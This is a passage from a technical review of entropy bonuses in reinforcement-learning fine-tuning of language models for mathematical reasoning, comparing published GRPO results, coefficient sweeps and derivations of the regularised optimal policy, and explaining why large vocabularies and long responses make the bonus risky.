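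The Qwen2.5-7B result is the best evidence that the bonus can do harm. Accuracy fell on all five benchmarks, by 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and by 5.0 on MATH500. Lochab and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each of the 500 problems in MATH500, and sampling chance cannot explain a 5-point drop over 32,000 responses. The bonus itself may not be the cause, though, because four other existing methods for preserving diversity also scored between 2.0 and 5.3 points below GRPO on this model. Only the paper's own method, UCPO, came close to GRPO, at 33.94%. Perhaps this model does best when training quickly narrows the range of its responses, or perhaps the single GRPO run happened to be a good one. Repeat runs of the baseline would help to tell these explanations apart, but the paper has none.

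Sampling temperature may also explain some of the difference between these results. Temperature divides every logit before the softmax, so values below 1 sharpen the distribution. In the earlier three-token example, a temperature of 0.6 raises the likeliest token from 0.90 to 0.98. Jiang and colleagues tested at 0.6, as did Shen. That temperature removes much of the randomness that a bonus might have added. Lochab and colleagues tested at 1.0, where all of that randomness can reduce accuracy. But their two distilled models lost little or no accuracy at the same temperature, so temperature is at most part of the explanation.

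### What the averages hide

The small gain that Jiang and colleagues found on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes entirely from one benchmark:

| Benchmark | Without bonus | With bonus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.5% | 28.0% | +6.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 15.4% | 14.1% | −1.3 |
| AMC | 61.1% | 58.9% | −2.2 |
| MATH500 | 81.2% | 80.4% | −0.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 42.0% | 40.9% | −1.1 |

Without AIME 2024, the average would have fallen by about 1.4 points. A simple average gives AIME 2024's 30 questions as much weight as the 500 in MATH500.

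Shen's results on the same model show the opposite pattern. With the bonus, the AIME 2024 score fell from 25.0% to 21.4%, while the average over six benchmarks rose slightly. In Shen's other two comparisons, the AIME 2024 score fell by 2.5 points each time and the average rose. Each AIME score is based on 120 responses, so each drop amounts to only three or four correct answers.

Another reason to be suspicious of the 6.5-point gain is that Jiang and colleagues tracked entropy during training and found that a coefficient of 0.001 gave little or no control over it. The policy still converged early, as it did without the bonus. If the bonus barely changed entropy, the two runs probably scored differently for other reasons. The losses on the other four benchmarks are therefore also poor evidence that high entropy is harmful.

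On the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average also combines large gains and losses. The bonus raised all three competition scores, by as much as 4.0 points on AMC, but lowered MATH500 by 6.5 points and OlympiadBench by 5.4. Llama 3.1-8B solved few problems with or without the bonus, so its drop of 0.7 points is a tenth of its accuracy.

The sign of the effect may depend on whether the model is distilled. The five comparisons on distilled models range from −0.1 to +0.9 points, while the six on other models range from −2.7 to +0.3 and include three falls of more than half a point. But results for the same model can vary between papers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost 1.1 points in Jiang and colleagues' training and gained 0.3 in Shen's. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained slightly in both. It may also be the model that lost 2.7 points, which Lochab and colleagues call Qwen2.5-7B in their results and Qwen2.5-Math-7B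 in their training settings.

### Changing the coefficient

Any single comparison could simply have used the wrong coefficient. Lochab and colleagues therefore trained the distilled 1.5B model at four coefficients, holding everything else fixed. These averages cover four benchmarks, without AIME 2025:

| Coefficient | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO) | 47.13% | 81.85% |
| 0.0005 | 46.44% | 80.31% |
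| 0.001 | 47.70% | 82.04% |
| 0.003 | 47.03% | 81.37% |
| 0.005 | 47.67% | 81.98% |

Neither column shows a trend. Accuracy falls, rises, falls and rises again as the coefficient grows, which is hard to explain as an effect of the coefficient. The five Pass@1 values have a standard deviation of 0.52 points, about the same as Fu and colleagues found across seeds of plain GRPO. A tenfold change in the coefficient therefore changed accuracy about as much as a new random seed might have. The low Pass@64 at 0.0005 comes mostly from AIME 2024, where the model solved 16 of the 30 problems at least once, compared with 19 under GRPO.

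The choice of benchmarks can reverse the result. A bonus of 0.001 raises Pass@1 by 0.6 points in this table, but in the five-benchmark comparison Pass@1 for the same run drops by 0.1 points, because accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 20.2% to 17.2%.

Pass@64 varied by 1.7 points over a tenfold range of entropy coefficients and by 3.7 points over a fivefold range of UCPO's strength setting. These results give little support to Lochab and colleagues' conclusion that the entropy bonus is more sensitive to its coefficient than UCPO is to its strength setting. Better evidence for UCPO is that its Pass@64 was above GRPO's at four of the five settings tried, while the bonus beat GRPO at two of four, and only by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

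Cui and colleagues also varied the bonus's coefficient. According to Shen, their validation accuracy on some mathematics tasks stayed the same as the coefficient changed. Jiang and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that the bonus is highly sensitive to its coefficient, since a small one brings little gain and a large one makes entropy explode. Both descriptions can be true if entropy responds strongly to the coefficient but accuracy does not, at least until the generated text becomes incoherent.

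The coefficient at which an entropy bonus does damage differs between set-ups, so a value that worked in one paper is a poor guide for another. A coefficient of 0.005 made entropy explode by step 40 when Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it did no visible damage when Lochab and colleagues trained the distilled 1.5B model. Jiang and colleagues also used 16 updates per batch and an upper clipping limit of 0.28, while Lochab and colleagues used one update and a limit of 0.2. Jin and colleagues found that the looser limit raises entropy by itself, so adding a bonus may more easily raise it too far. The coefficients may not even be on the same scale, because Jiang and colleagues average entropy over the tokens of a response, while Shen's formula sums it.

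### Accuracy over several samples

If the bonus preserves more lines of reasoning, its benefit should be clearest when a model gets many attempts. Lochab and colleagues found higher Pass@64 on all three models, by 0.2, 2.1 and 0.6 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, the bonus lowered single-sample accuracy by 2.7 points and raised Pass@64 by 0.6, so the loss outweighs the gain unless someone can check every answer.

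The largest of these gains, 2.05 points on the distilled 7B model, comes almost entirely from three problems. With the bonus, the model solved two more problems on AIME 2024 and one more on AIME 2025, which together account for 2.0 points.

Fu and colleagues found the reverse, with Pass@32 falling by 0.6 points on the 1.5B model and by 0.3 on the 7B model, even though single-sample accuracy rose slightly. Scores on short tests again changed much more than these averages. On the 1.5B model, Pass@32 fell by 8.5 points on AIME 2024 and rose by 6.3 on AIME 2025. Both groups tested the same two distilled models, so neither the metric nor the choice of model explains the disagreement.

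The entropy bonus changed majority-vote accuracy just as little. In Jiang and colleagues' runs, it rose by 0.5 and 0.4 points for the two Qwen models and fell by 0.1 for Llama. With the bonus, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got one more question right on each AIME, scored 3.6 points lower on AMC and 0.9 lower on OlympiadBench, and scored the same on MATH500.

Lochab and colleagues also measured variety among correct responses more directly. For each correct response, they computed the share of its formulas that appear in no other correct response to the same problem. The average was 0.182 for GRPO and 0.154 with the bonus, the lowest of the seven methods they compared. The share was slightly higher with the bonus than with GRPO on AIME, but lower on the other three benchmark groups. Formulas are an imperfect sign of different reasoning, since the same idea in new notation counts as different, but a bonus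 that worked as intended should still have raised the average.

### Reaching the same accuracy sooner

An entropy bonus may shorten training, a benefit that final accuracy doesn't measure. Shen recorded the computing time each method needed to reach GRPO's best score. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO took 57 GPU-hours and the version with the bonus took 49. On the distilled 1.5B model, the figures were 237 and 215. The bonus reduced total computing time by 14% and 9%, even though calculating the entropy increased the compute needed for each update by 4% to 8%.

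The advantage did not last. In the first of these experiments, both versions stopped improving after roughly 175 steps, when GRPO had lost most of its entropy and the bonus run's entropy had begun to fluctuate sharply. Fu and colleagues describe a similar pattern, using a score that combines the gain in accuracy with the entropy the model has kept. The bonus run scored higher than GRPO for a time, then drifted back towards GRPO's score.

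Each of Shen's timings comes from a single run, and chance partly determines when a noisy curve first crosses a threshold. But if accuracy rises faster early on and then levels off at the same point, that would be consistent with the small differences in final accuracy reported elsewhere.

### How well did researchers tune the bonus?

People who propose a new method have more reason to tune it carefully than to tune the baselines. The four papers differ in how much effort went into tuning the entropy bonus.

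Lochab and colleagues did the most tuning. They swept the coefficient on their smallest model and used the best value, 0.001, in the main comparison. They give no coefficient for the two larger models. They probably reused 0.001, and if so, nobody checked whether another value would have avoided the loss on Qwen2.5-7B.

Fu and colleagues tried five coefficients for their method, VEPO, but list only one for the plain bonus, 0.001, at both model sizes. They took baseline settings from earlier papers or tuned them on validation problems, but don't say which they did for the bonus. Jiang and colleagues report two values on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One was too weak to keep entropy up and the other made it explode, so any useful range probably lies between them. Shen kept the bonus fixed at 0.002 but let the coefficient of the proposed method, AEnt, vary between 0.0006 and 0.009 during training on the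 smaller Qwen model.

A related method gives some idea of how much this matters. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, add an amount to each token's advantage that grows with the token's entropy, up to half the size of the original advantage. This changes how strongly training reinforces a token, but does not directly reward the model for being uncertain. Cheng and colleagues report that it consistently improved Pass@1. Three of the four papers discussed here also ran it as a baseline, in six comparisons:

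| Comparison | No entropy term | Plain bonus | Method of Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lochab and colleagues, distilled 1.5B | 41.75% | 41.61% | 40.11% |
| Lochab and colleagues, distilled 7B | 47.38% | 48.00% | 46.38% |
| Lochab and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.05% | 31.36% | 32.08% |
| Fu and colleagues, distilled 1.5B | 48.4% | 48.7% | 46.8% |
| Fu and colleagues, distilled 7B | 58.9% | 59.2% | 58.5% |
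| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.2% | 44.5% | 43.5% |

Cheng and colleagues' method lowered single-sample accuracy in all six cases, by 0.4 to 2.0 points. The original gains may have been specific to the original set-up, or methods may do worse when someone other than their inventors runs them. If the second explanation is right, the plain bonus is at a particular disadvantage, because in all eleven comparisons the people running it were promoting another method. Even so, the plain bonus did better than Cheng and colleagues' method in five of the six cases.

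The common practice of reporting whichever version of a model scores highest on the test benchmarks may instead have made the bonus look better than it is. Jiang and colleagues chose that version from models saved every ten steps over 714 steps, and Shen chose the version with the best average test score. Choosing the best of many noisy measurements raises every method's score, and it raises the score most for runs that fluctuate. It also hides any late decline, because the reported version comes from before the decline began. If a bonus makes the end of training unstable, as Shen observed, comparing the best versions will not fully show the harm.

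The eleven comparisons also include no model with more than 8 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that better exploration may matter more for larger models. As Shen notes, neither GRPO nor DAPO, an open-source system for large-scale training, includes an entropy bonus. DAPO loosens the upper clipping limit instead. DAPO evidently works without the bonus, but this doesn't show how accurate its model would have been with it.

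## When does a pull towards uniform probabilities conflict with the best policy?

The conflict arises when wrong responses outnumber correct ones so heavily that spreading probability over them adds more to the training objective than answering correctly does. An exact formula gives the point at which this happens for a single prompt. It describes the policy that training with a bonus would reach if it ran to completion, which can't be inferred from benchmark scores from short runs.

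### The best policy when entropy counts

Suppose a prompt has $N$ possible responses, and the objective is the expected reward plus $\beta$ times the sequence entropy:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y).$$

(GRPO's formula uses $\beta$ for the KL penalty. Here $\beta$ is the weight on sequence entropy, and the KL penalty's weight will be $\kappa$.) Now define a policy that gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$:

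$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log\pi^*(y) + \beta\log Z$. Putting this into the objective turns it into

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical. So $\pi^*$ is the one best policy for this objective.

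With rewards of 0 and 1, each correct response has weight $e^{1/\beta}$ and each wrong one has weight 1. If $m$ of the $N$ responses are correct, the total probability of a wrong response is

$$\text{error mass} = \frac{N-m}{N-m+m\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

All correct responses are equally likely at this optimum, whatever the value of $\beta$. The bonus therefore favours an even spread over correct solutions, whereas plain GRPO does not. But each wrong response also gets some probability, and there may be very many wrong responses.

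For a million responses of which ten are correct, the formula gives:

| $\beta$ | Error mass |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 82% |
| 0.07 | 5.9% |
| 0.05 | 0.02% |

When $m = 10$ of $N = 1{,}000{,}000$ possible responses are correct, halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 takes the best policy from mostly wrong to almost always right. The best policy is right half the time when $1/\beta = \log\frac{N-m}{m}$, which gives $\beta = 0.087$. At $\beta = 0.1$, choosing uniformly among the correct responses scores 1.23 on the combined objective, choosing uniformly among all responses scores 1.38, and the best policy scores 1.40.

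The same coefficient is harmless when there are few incorrect outputs. With three possible outputs and one correct, $\beta = 0.1$ leaves only 0.009% of the probability on the two incorrect outputs.

### A thousand tokens

Language models have far more than a million possible responses. Suppose each response has 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000, and counts as correct only if every token is one of ten acceptable ones at its position. Then $N = 150{,}000^{1000}$ and $m = 10^{1000}$, so

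$$\log\frac{N}{m} = 1000\,\log 15{,}000 \approx 9{,}616.$$

The optimal policy now shifts abruptly from almost no errors to almost all errors around $\beta = 1/9{,}616$, or about 0.0001. At $\beta = 0.00010$, the probability of an error is about $e^{-384}$, which is effectively zero. At $\beta = 0.00011$, nearly all the probability is on errors, and the typical error is a string of random tokens.

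A correct answer earns a reward of 1 however long it is, while the entropy bonus is added at every token. Choosing evenly among 150,000 tokens has 9.6 nats more entropy than choosing evenly among ten. Over 1,000 tokens, with a bonus coefficient of $\beta = 0.001$, this difference adds 9.6 to the total bonus, nearly ten times the reward for a correct answer.

The threshold depends more on response length than on the assumed number of acceptable tokens. Assuming 1,000 acceptable tokens per position instead of ten raises it only to 0.0002, while a response of 10,000 tokens lowers it tenfold.

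### Comparing the threshold with real coefficients

The entropy coefficients $\lambda$ in the published comparisons mostly lie between 0.0005 and 0.005. Whether these are dangerously high compared with a $\beta$ of 0.0001 depends on how the loss averages its terms. If the loss averages the entropy over tokens, as GRPO does with the reward term, both terms shrink by the same factor and $\beta$ equals $\lambda$. If it averages only the entropy, $\beta$ is $\lambda$ divided by the length.

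For $\lambda = 0.001$ and 1,000 tokens, this gives:

| What the loss averages over tokens | Equivalent $\beta$ | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Both terms, or neither | 0.001 | about 10 times higher |
| Only the entropy | 0.000001 | about 100 times lower |
| Only the reward term | 1 | about 10,000 times higher |

When the loss averages only the entropy, the threshold for $\lambda$ is $1/\log 15{,}000$, or about 0.1, for a response of any length.

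GRPO also divides the reward term by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the reward term and at least halves the equivalent $\beta$. With two correct responses in a group of eight, a coefficient of 0.001 is equivalent to 0.00043 without the division. That is still four times the threshold if the loss averages both terms.

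In the sweep by Lochab and colleagues, a coefficient of 0.005 did no visible damage. Either their code averaged only the entropy, or training stopped well short of the optimum. The second explanation is plausible in any case, because a pretrained model's text is very far from random at the start and each update changes the model only a little.

### Does a small enough bonus remove all errors?

Lochab and colleagues state in their Theorem 5.2, which covers the same objective, that below some positive threshold for $\beta$ the best policy puts no probability on wrong responses and spreads it evenly over the correct ones. The exponential formula contradicts the claim about wrong responses. It gives each wrong response a weight of 1, so the response's probability is positive at every positive $\beta$.

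Suppose a policy puts probability $\epsilon$ on wrong responses, and we move that probability to a correct response. The reward rises by $\epsilon$. The proof wrongly assumes that entropy changes by at most a constant times $\epsilon$, where the constant is no larger than $\log N$. If that were true, the move would increase the reward plus $\beta$ times the entropy whenever $\beta$ is below one over that constant. But the slope of $-p\log p$ is $-\log p - 1$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no constant is large enough for every $\epsilon$.

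The toy policy from the same paper has 20 outputs, three of which are correct. If the policy starts with its probability split evenly over those three, moving one millionth of the probability to a wrong output lowers the reward by one millionth. It also adds about 13.7 millionths of a nat of entropy, which raises the entropy bonus by 1.37 millionths at $\beta = 0.1$. A policy that makes a few errors therefore scores higher on reward plus bonus than one that is always correct.

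The discrepancy can be large. For 20 outputs, the proof covers every $\beta$ below $1/\log 20$, or 0.33. At $\beta = 0.3$, the formula gives a 17% probability of a wrong output. This falls to 0.026% at 0.1 and to about one in 86 million at 0.05, so in practice a small enough $\beta$ does make errors negligible in this toy example. In Lochab and colleagues' own simulation, the probability of wrong outputs grew steadily with the coefficient, which fits the formula better than the theorem.

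The theorem is true if it is restated as a limit. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a broad class of decision problems, that as the entropy weight goes to zero, the best regularised policy approaches the most random of the policies that maximise reward. The proof assumes that the system can keep returning to earlier states, which is impossible in text generation because the text only grows. For a single prompt, however, the exponential formula gives the same limit directly. An even spread over correct responses is therefore still a reasonable target. Some other objectives, including Lochab and colleagues' UCPO, reach it without any errors even when their strength is positive.

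### Shen's two bounds

Shen studies the same conflict by asking how far a policy's reward can be from the best achievable reward when training has nearly stopped, meaning that the gradient (the direction and size of the next improvement) has a length of at most some small number $\epsilon$.

Shen's Proposition 1 covers training without a bonus. It first shows that the gradient's length is at most twice the policy's entropy, so a policy that has lost its entropy has also almost stopped learning. This is easy to see for a single choice. Reinforcement changes the logit of option $a$ in proportion to $\pi(a)A(a)$, and an option's advantage can't exceed $1-\pi(a)$ in size because a nearly certain option is itself the average. Both factors can't be large when one option has almost all the probability. The proposition then bounds the shortfall in reward:

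$$\text{shortfall} \le \frac{\epsilon}{C}.$$

The constant $C$ is proportional to the probability of the policy's most likely optimal response. A policy can stop learning while it is still wrong, and the bound allows a large shortfall if the policy rarely produces a correct response.

Proposition 2 covers training with the bonus. In the notation used here, with $m$ now counting the optimal responses, it says

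$$\text{shortfall} \le \frac{\epsilon^2}{2\beta\,C_\beta} + \beta\log\frac{N}{m}.$$

The first term, the optimisation error, depends on $\epsilon^2$, so it shrinks faster than $\epsilon/C$ as training converges. The second term is a bias that remains even if training runs perfectly. Since $\log N$ is the response length times the log of the vocabulary size, the bias grows with both. It is also larger when optimal responses are rare.

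In the 1,000-token example, the bias term equals $9{,}616\,\beta$. It reaches 1, the largest possible shortfall, when $\beta$ is about 0.0001, which is the same threshold the exact formula gives. Below the threshold, the bound is far above the true shortfall. For a million responses with ten correct and $\beta = 0.05$, the bias term alone is 0.58, while the true shortfall is 0.0002.

The optimisation terms are much less informative about language models. If the policy gives each token of a 1,000-token correct response a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-46}$, and $C$ is smaller still. Shen notes that a strong initial model or large batches can keep $C$ away from zero. This is harder for $C_\beta$, because the proof divides by the number of partial responses the model could write, which puts $C_\beta$ below $10^{-5000}$ for 1,000 tokens and this vocabulary.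 The improvement from $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon^2$ is therefore mathematically valid, but it guarantees nothing at this scale.

Shen illustrates the bias with a simulated choice among 100,000 actions. The best actions have a reward of 1, another 500 have a reward of 0.2, and the rest have none. Averaged over 20 runs, the entropy bonus helped when there were 10 or 15 best actions and made no difference when there were five or one. The bias is a poor explanation for this result because the coefficients Shen selected by search were 0.0005 to 0.0007, and at those values the bias term is below 0.01. A more likely cause is that training rarely finds the best action. When there is only one, a batch of 64 samples at the start of training has roughly a 0.2% chance of containing it.

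### When the right choice needs precision

The bonus can also distort a policy several steps before the choice that matters. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example with continuous actions between −1 and 1. At the start, negative actions lead to a good state and positive actions to a bad one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn a reward of 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1.

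The best policy goes to the good state and then acts precisely. Acting precisely means using a tenth of the available range, which gives up $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats, of entropy compared with the bad state, where any action will do. Zhang and colleagues set the entropy weight to 1, so the lost entropy counts for 2.3 in the combined objective, more than the difference in reward, which is 2. By the exponential formula, the best policy for the combined objective goes to the bad state about 58% of the time. If it reaches the good state, it acts correctly there almost every time, so the error comes almost entirely from the earlier choice. Lowering the entropy weight below about 0.86 would make the policy favor the good state.

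When Zhang and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on this problem, its policy settled in the middle of the wrong half, while PPO found the right half. They also prove that, for any decision problem and any state in it, one can add states that make the entropy-seeking policy behave arbitrarily there without changing the best policy. More exploration or data would not help, because the added states change which policy is optimal under the entropy-seeking objective.

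That theorem shows what is possible but not how often it happens. In one of the paper's realistic tasks, a simulated quadrotor has to follow a path. Soft actor-critic learned the task with simplified physics but always failed with a more realistic model, while PPO succeeded from the same starting point. Zhang and colleagues do not conclude that entropy is bad for control in general, since soft actor-critic does well on many standard benchmarks.

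A mathematical derivation has a similar structure if one approach needs an exact sequence of steps and another allows endless vague text. The comparison holds only if the bonus counts future entropy, as in soft actor-critic and the sequence objective above, rather than being applied separately at each token.

### What the bonus does for training speed

A biased optimum may be worth accepting if the bonus makes training much faster or more reliable. Ahmed and colleagues studied this experimentally in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2019). Zhang and colleagues credit them with the explanation that entropy smooths the optimisation landscape, so that the objective changes less abruptly as the parameters change and gradient steps are less likely to get stuck.

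The best-known theory comes from Mei and colleagues (2020) and covers policies that have a separate logit for every action in every state. *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) summarises the result. Without an entropy bonus, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps, so cutting it tenfold takes ten times as many steps. With the bonus, the shortfall shrinks like $e^{-ct}$ for some constant $c$, so each tenfold cut takes the same number of additional steps. However, the shortfall with the bonus is measured from the best policy for the combined objective, which is not the most accurate policy.

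A case with just one correct and one wrong response makes the trade-off concrete. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct response and let a single parameter $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ control it. Each training step then changes $z$ in proportion to

$$p(1-p)\,(1-\beta z).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ makes learning slow whenever the policy is nearly certain, even if it is certain of the wrong response. The bonus contributes the factor $1-\beta z$. This is above 1 while the correct response is the less likely one, and below 1 afterwards. With a learning rate of 1, the approximate numbers of steps are:

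| Change in $p$ | No bonus | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 50% | 1,010 | 640 |
| 50% to 99% | 108 | 170 |

The bonus helps the policy move away from a confident mistake, but slows learning once the policy prefers the right response. Overall, the policy reaches $p = 99\%$ in about a quarter fewer steps with the bonus than without it. But the bonus stops progress at $z = 10$, where $p$ is 99.995%. Training without a bonus passes that level after about 23,000 steps and continues to improve.

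This example also shows that exponential convergence can still be slow. Close to the regularised optimum, $p(1-p)$ is so small that the remaining distance in $z$ takes about 220,000 steps to shrink by a factor of $e$. In Mei and colleagues' analysis, the guaranteed rate likewise depends on the square of the smallest probability that the policy gives to any action. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that probability is at most 1 in 150,000 and usually far smaller.

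Chen and colleagues extend the exponential rate to problems with continuous states and actions. In their policies, each logit is a weighted sum of fixed features. They assume that these features can represent the long-term value of every action exactly and that the gradients are exact. A language model learns its features during training and estimates gradients from a few samples, so the theorem does not apply to it, although the mechanism may still help.

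### Shrinking the bonus over time

One way to keep the early benefit and remove the bias is to start with a large $\beta$ and reduce it during training. The optimum then moves towards the even spread over correct responses. Zeng and colleagues prove that such a schedule works in a two-level problem, where an outer procedure adjusts the reward and an inner one trains a policy on it. To find exact solutions, they decrease the entropy weight in proportion to $k^{-1/20}$, where $k$ is the number of steps.

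At this rate, the weight only halves after a million steps, and reducing it from 0.001 to 0.0001 would take $10^{20}$ steps. The guarantee is also weak. Zeng and colleagues measure progress by the squared length of the outer problem's gradient, and their bound on it shrinks in proportion to $k^{-1/10}$, compared with $k^{-1/3}$ for a fixed entropy weight. A tenfold reduction in the bound therefore takes ten billion times as many steps with the shrinking weight, but a thousand times as many with the fixed one. However, the faster guarantee is for the wrong problem, because a fixed weight leaves the bias in place.

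These are worst-case bounds, so a faster schedule may work well even without a proof. Zeng and colleagues tested their schedule on a 10-by-10 grid world and on a small language model trained to write cheerful tweets. They report that a fixed weight generally gave a worse solution to the original problem. Neither task resembles long mathematical reasoning, where the weight may need to fall by several orders of magnitude before the optimum stops being random text.

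### Adding a KL penalty

An ordinary KL penalty leads to the same exponential form, but with the reference model's probabilities in front. For a penalty of weight $\kappa$ and no entropy bonus, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\kappa}.$$

Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, and Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, both start from this result. With rewards of 0 and 1, the error mass depends only on $\kappa$ and on the reference model's accuracy $p_0$:

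$$\text{error mass} = \frac{1-p_0}{1-p_0+p_0\,e^{1/\kappa}}.$$

The entropy bonus has the uniform distribution as its reference model, so the reference model's accuracy is $p_0 = m/N$, or $15{,}000^{-1000}$ in the 1,000-token example. A pretrained model that solves even one problem in a thousand is a far better reference. With $p_0 = 0.001$ and a weight of 0.1, the error mass is 4.3%, regardless of vocabulary size or response length.

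Under a penalty for diverging from the reference model, the optimal policy keeps correct responses in their old proportions. If the reference model produces one correct solution 100 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy. Lee and colleagues blame this for the neglect of rare correct solutions, but they also argue that removing the penalty makes training less stable.

With both terms in the objective, the same derivation gives

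$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\kappa/(\kappa+\beta)}\;e^{r(y)/(\kappa+\beta)}.$$

The exponent on the reference model is below 1, which flattens its distribution. If the two weights, $\kappa$ and $\beta$, are equal, the exponent is one half, and a ratio of 100 between the probabilities of two correct solutions becomes 10. The reward also has less effect, because it is divided by $\kappa+\beta$ instead of $\kappa$.

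If the reference model in the 1,000-token example picks an unacceptable token 0.1% of the time, with the probability spread evenly within each group of tokens, its accuracy is 37%. *DeepSeekMath* uses a KL weight of $\kappa = 0.04$. With that value, and with both weights applied to the whole response, flattening alone would lower the accuracy to about 22% at $\beta = 0.001$, but the reward more than offsets this and the error mass is around $10^{-10}$. At $\beta = 0.01$, the error mass is 99.9%. The threshold for $\beta$ is near 0.009, almost 90 times as high as without the KL penalty.

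The threshold will differ in a real model, whose unlikely tokens are not all equally unlikely. But the example suggests that a bonus that would ruin the policy on its own can be harmless when combined with a KL penalty, and that training recipes without the penalty leave much less room for error in setting the bonus.

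## Why are large vocabularies and long responses a problem for the bonus?

At any point in a response, most tokens in a large vocabulary are useless, and an entropy bonus makes nearly all of them more likely. A longer response gives the model more chances to sample one. The damage is usually small at common coefficients. But once a distribution starts to flatten, the bonus flattens it faster, so a somewhat larger coefficient can turn a model's output into random text within a few dozen training steps.

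### The effect on a single token

Training changes probabilities by changing logits. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, work out what happens to entropy when a single logit changes. If the logit $z_k$ of token $k$ rises slightly, softmax raises that token's probability and lowers every other probability by the same percentage:

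$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial z_k} = p_k(1-p_k), \qquad \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_k} = -p_i\,p_k \quad (i \neq k).$$

Small changes in probability change entropy by $-\sum_i \log p_i\,dp_i$, as in the covariance derivation. Combining these gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -p_k(1-p_k)\log p_k + p_k\sum_{i\neq k}p_i\log p_i = -p_k\,(\log p_k + H).$$

Wang and colleagues use this result to predict how rewards change entropy. The same result also describes the bonus, which changes each logit by $\lambda$ times this amount. The bonus lowers the logits of tokens with a probability above $e^{-H}$ and raises all the others.

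Suppose there are three plausible next tokens and 150,000 others, each with a probability of one in 100 million:

| | Total probability | Total push on logits | Total size of $1+\log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest token | 0.8985 | −0.251 | 0.9 |
| Second token | 0.09 | +0.182 | 1.4 |
| Third token | 0.01 | +0.042 | 3.6 |
| 150,000 others | 0.0015 | +0.027 | 2,600,000 |

The 150,000 unlikely tokens together have 0.15% of the probability but get 11% of the upward push. Most of the push, 72%, still goes to the second token, which may be a useful alternative.

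### Probabilities or logits?

The last column of the table uses a different measure, which makes the problem look much worse. In *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider how entropy changes with a token's probability instead of its logit. The slope of $-p\log p$, which is $-(1+\log p)$, has no upper limit.

Their Proposition 1 adds up the size of this factor over all tokens with a probability below some threshold $\delta$. At most $1/\delta$ tokens can have a probability of $\delta$ or more, since the total would otherwise exceed 1. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens therefore has at least $V - 1/\delta$ below the threshold, and for $\delta$ below $1/e$,

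$$\sum_{a:\,\pi(a)<\delta}\big|1+\log\pi(a)\big| \;\ge\; \Big(V-\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)\,\big|1+\log\delta\big|.$$

For Qwen2.5-7B's 152,064 tokens and $\delta = 0.001$, the bound is about 890,000. Hu and colleagues also found that, on average, fewer than five of these tokens have a probability above one in a million, so the actual sum is near 2 million or higher. They argue that this pressure builds up at every step and so grows with vocabulary size times response length.

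But the sum doesn't measure the size of any update. The gradient on a token's logit is roughly the gradient on its probability multiplied by $p$, which is tiny for these tokens. In the table, this multiplication reduces the total from 2.6 million to 0.027. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out this step. GRPO also applies its reward signal at every token, so a longer response doesn't by itself make the bonus stronger relative to the reward.

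If the logits could move independently, vocabulary size would matter little. When $n$ equally unlikely tokens share a total probability $q$, the combined push on their logits is $q\,(\log\frac{n}{q} - H)$. If ten such tokens, rather than 150,000, shared the 0.15%, the push would be about half as large.

A neural network can't adjust 150,000 logits independently, however. It computes them all from one internal vector, and shrinking that vector shrinks every logit, which has the same effect as raising the temperature. In the example, the unlikely tokens' share would grow like this:

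| Temperature | 150,000 tokens share the 0.15% | Ten tokens share the 0.15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 1.5 | 37% | 2.3% |
| 2.0 | 92% | 8% |

If the bonus flattens the distribution in this way, a large vocabulary is a serious problem. How much the bonus flattens it in real training is an empirical question.

Hu and colleagues trained a distilled 7B Qwen model in three ways to test whether the unlikely tokens cause the harm. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 was 57.9% without a bonus, 53.2% with a bonus over the whole vocabulary, and 58.1% with the same bonus restricted to likely tokens. The full bonus left the model slightly worse than before reinforcement learning, when it scored 54.6%.

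This is the most direct evidence that the unlikely tokens are the problem, but it rests on 30 questions and apparently one training run per version. The paper describes the scores as averages over eight responses per question, or 240 in total, but 240 responses can't produce 53.23% or 58.13%, so the scores may not come from equal numbers of responses.

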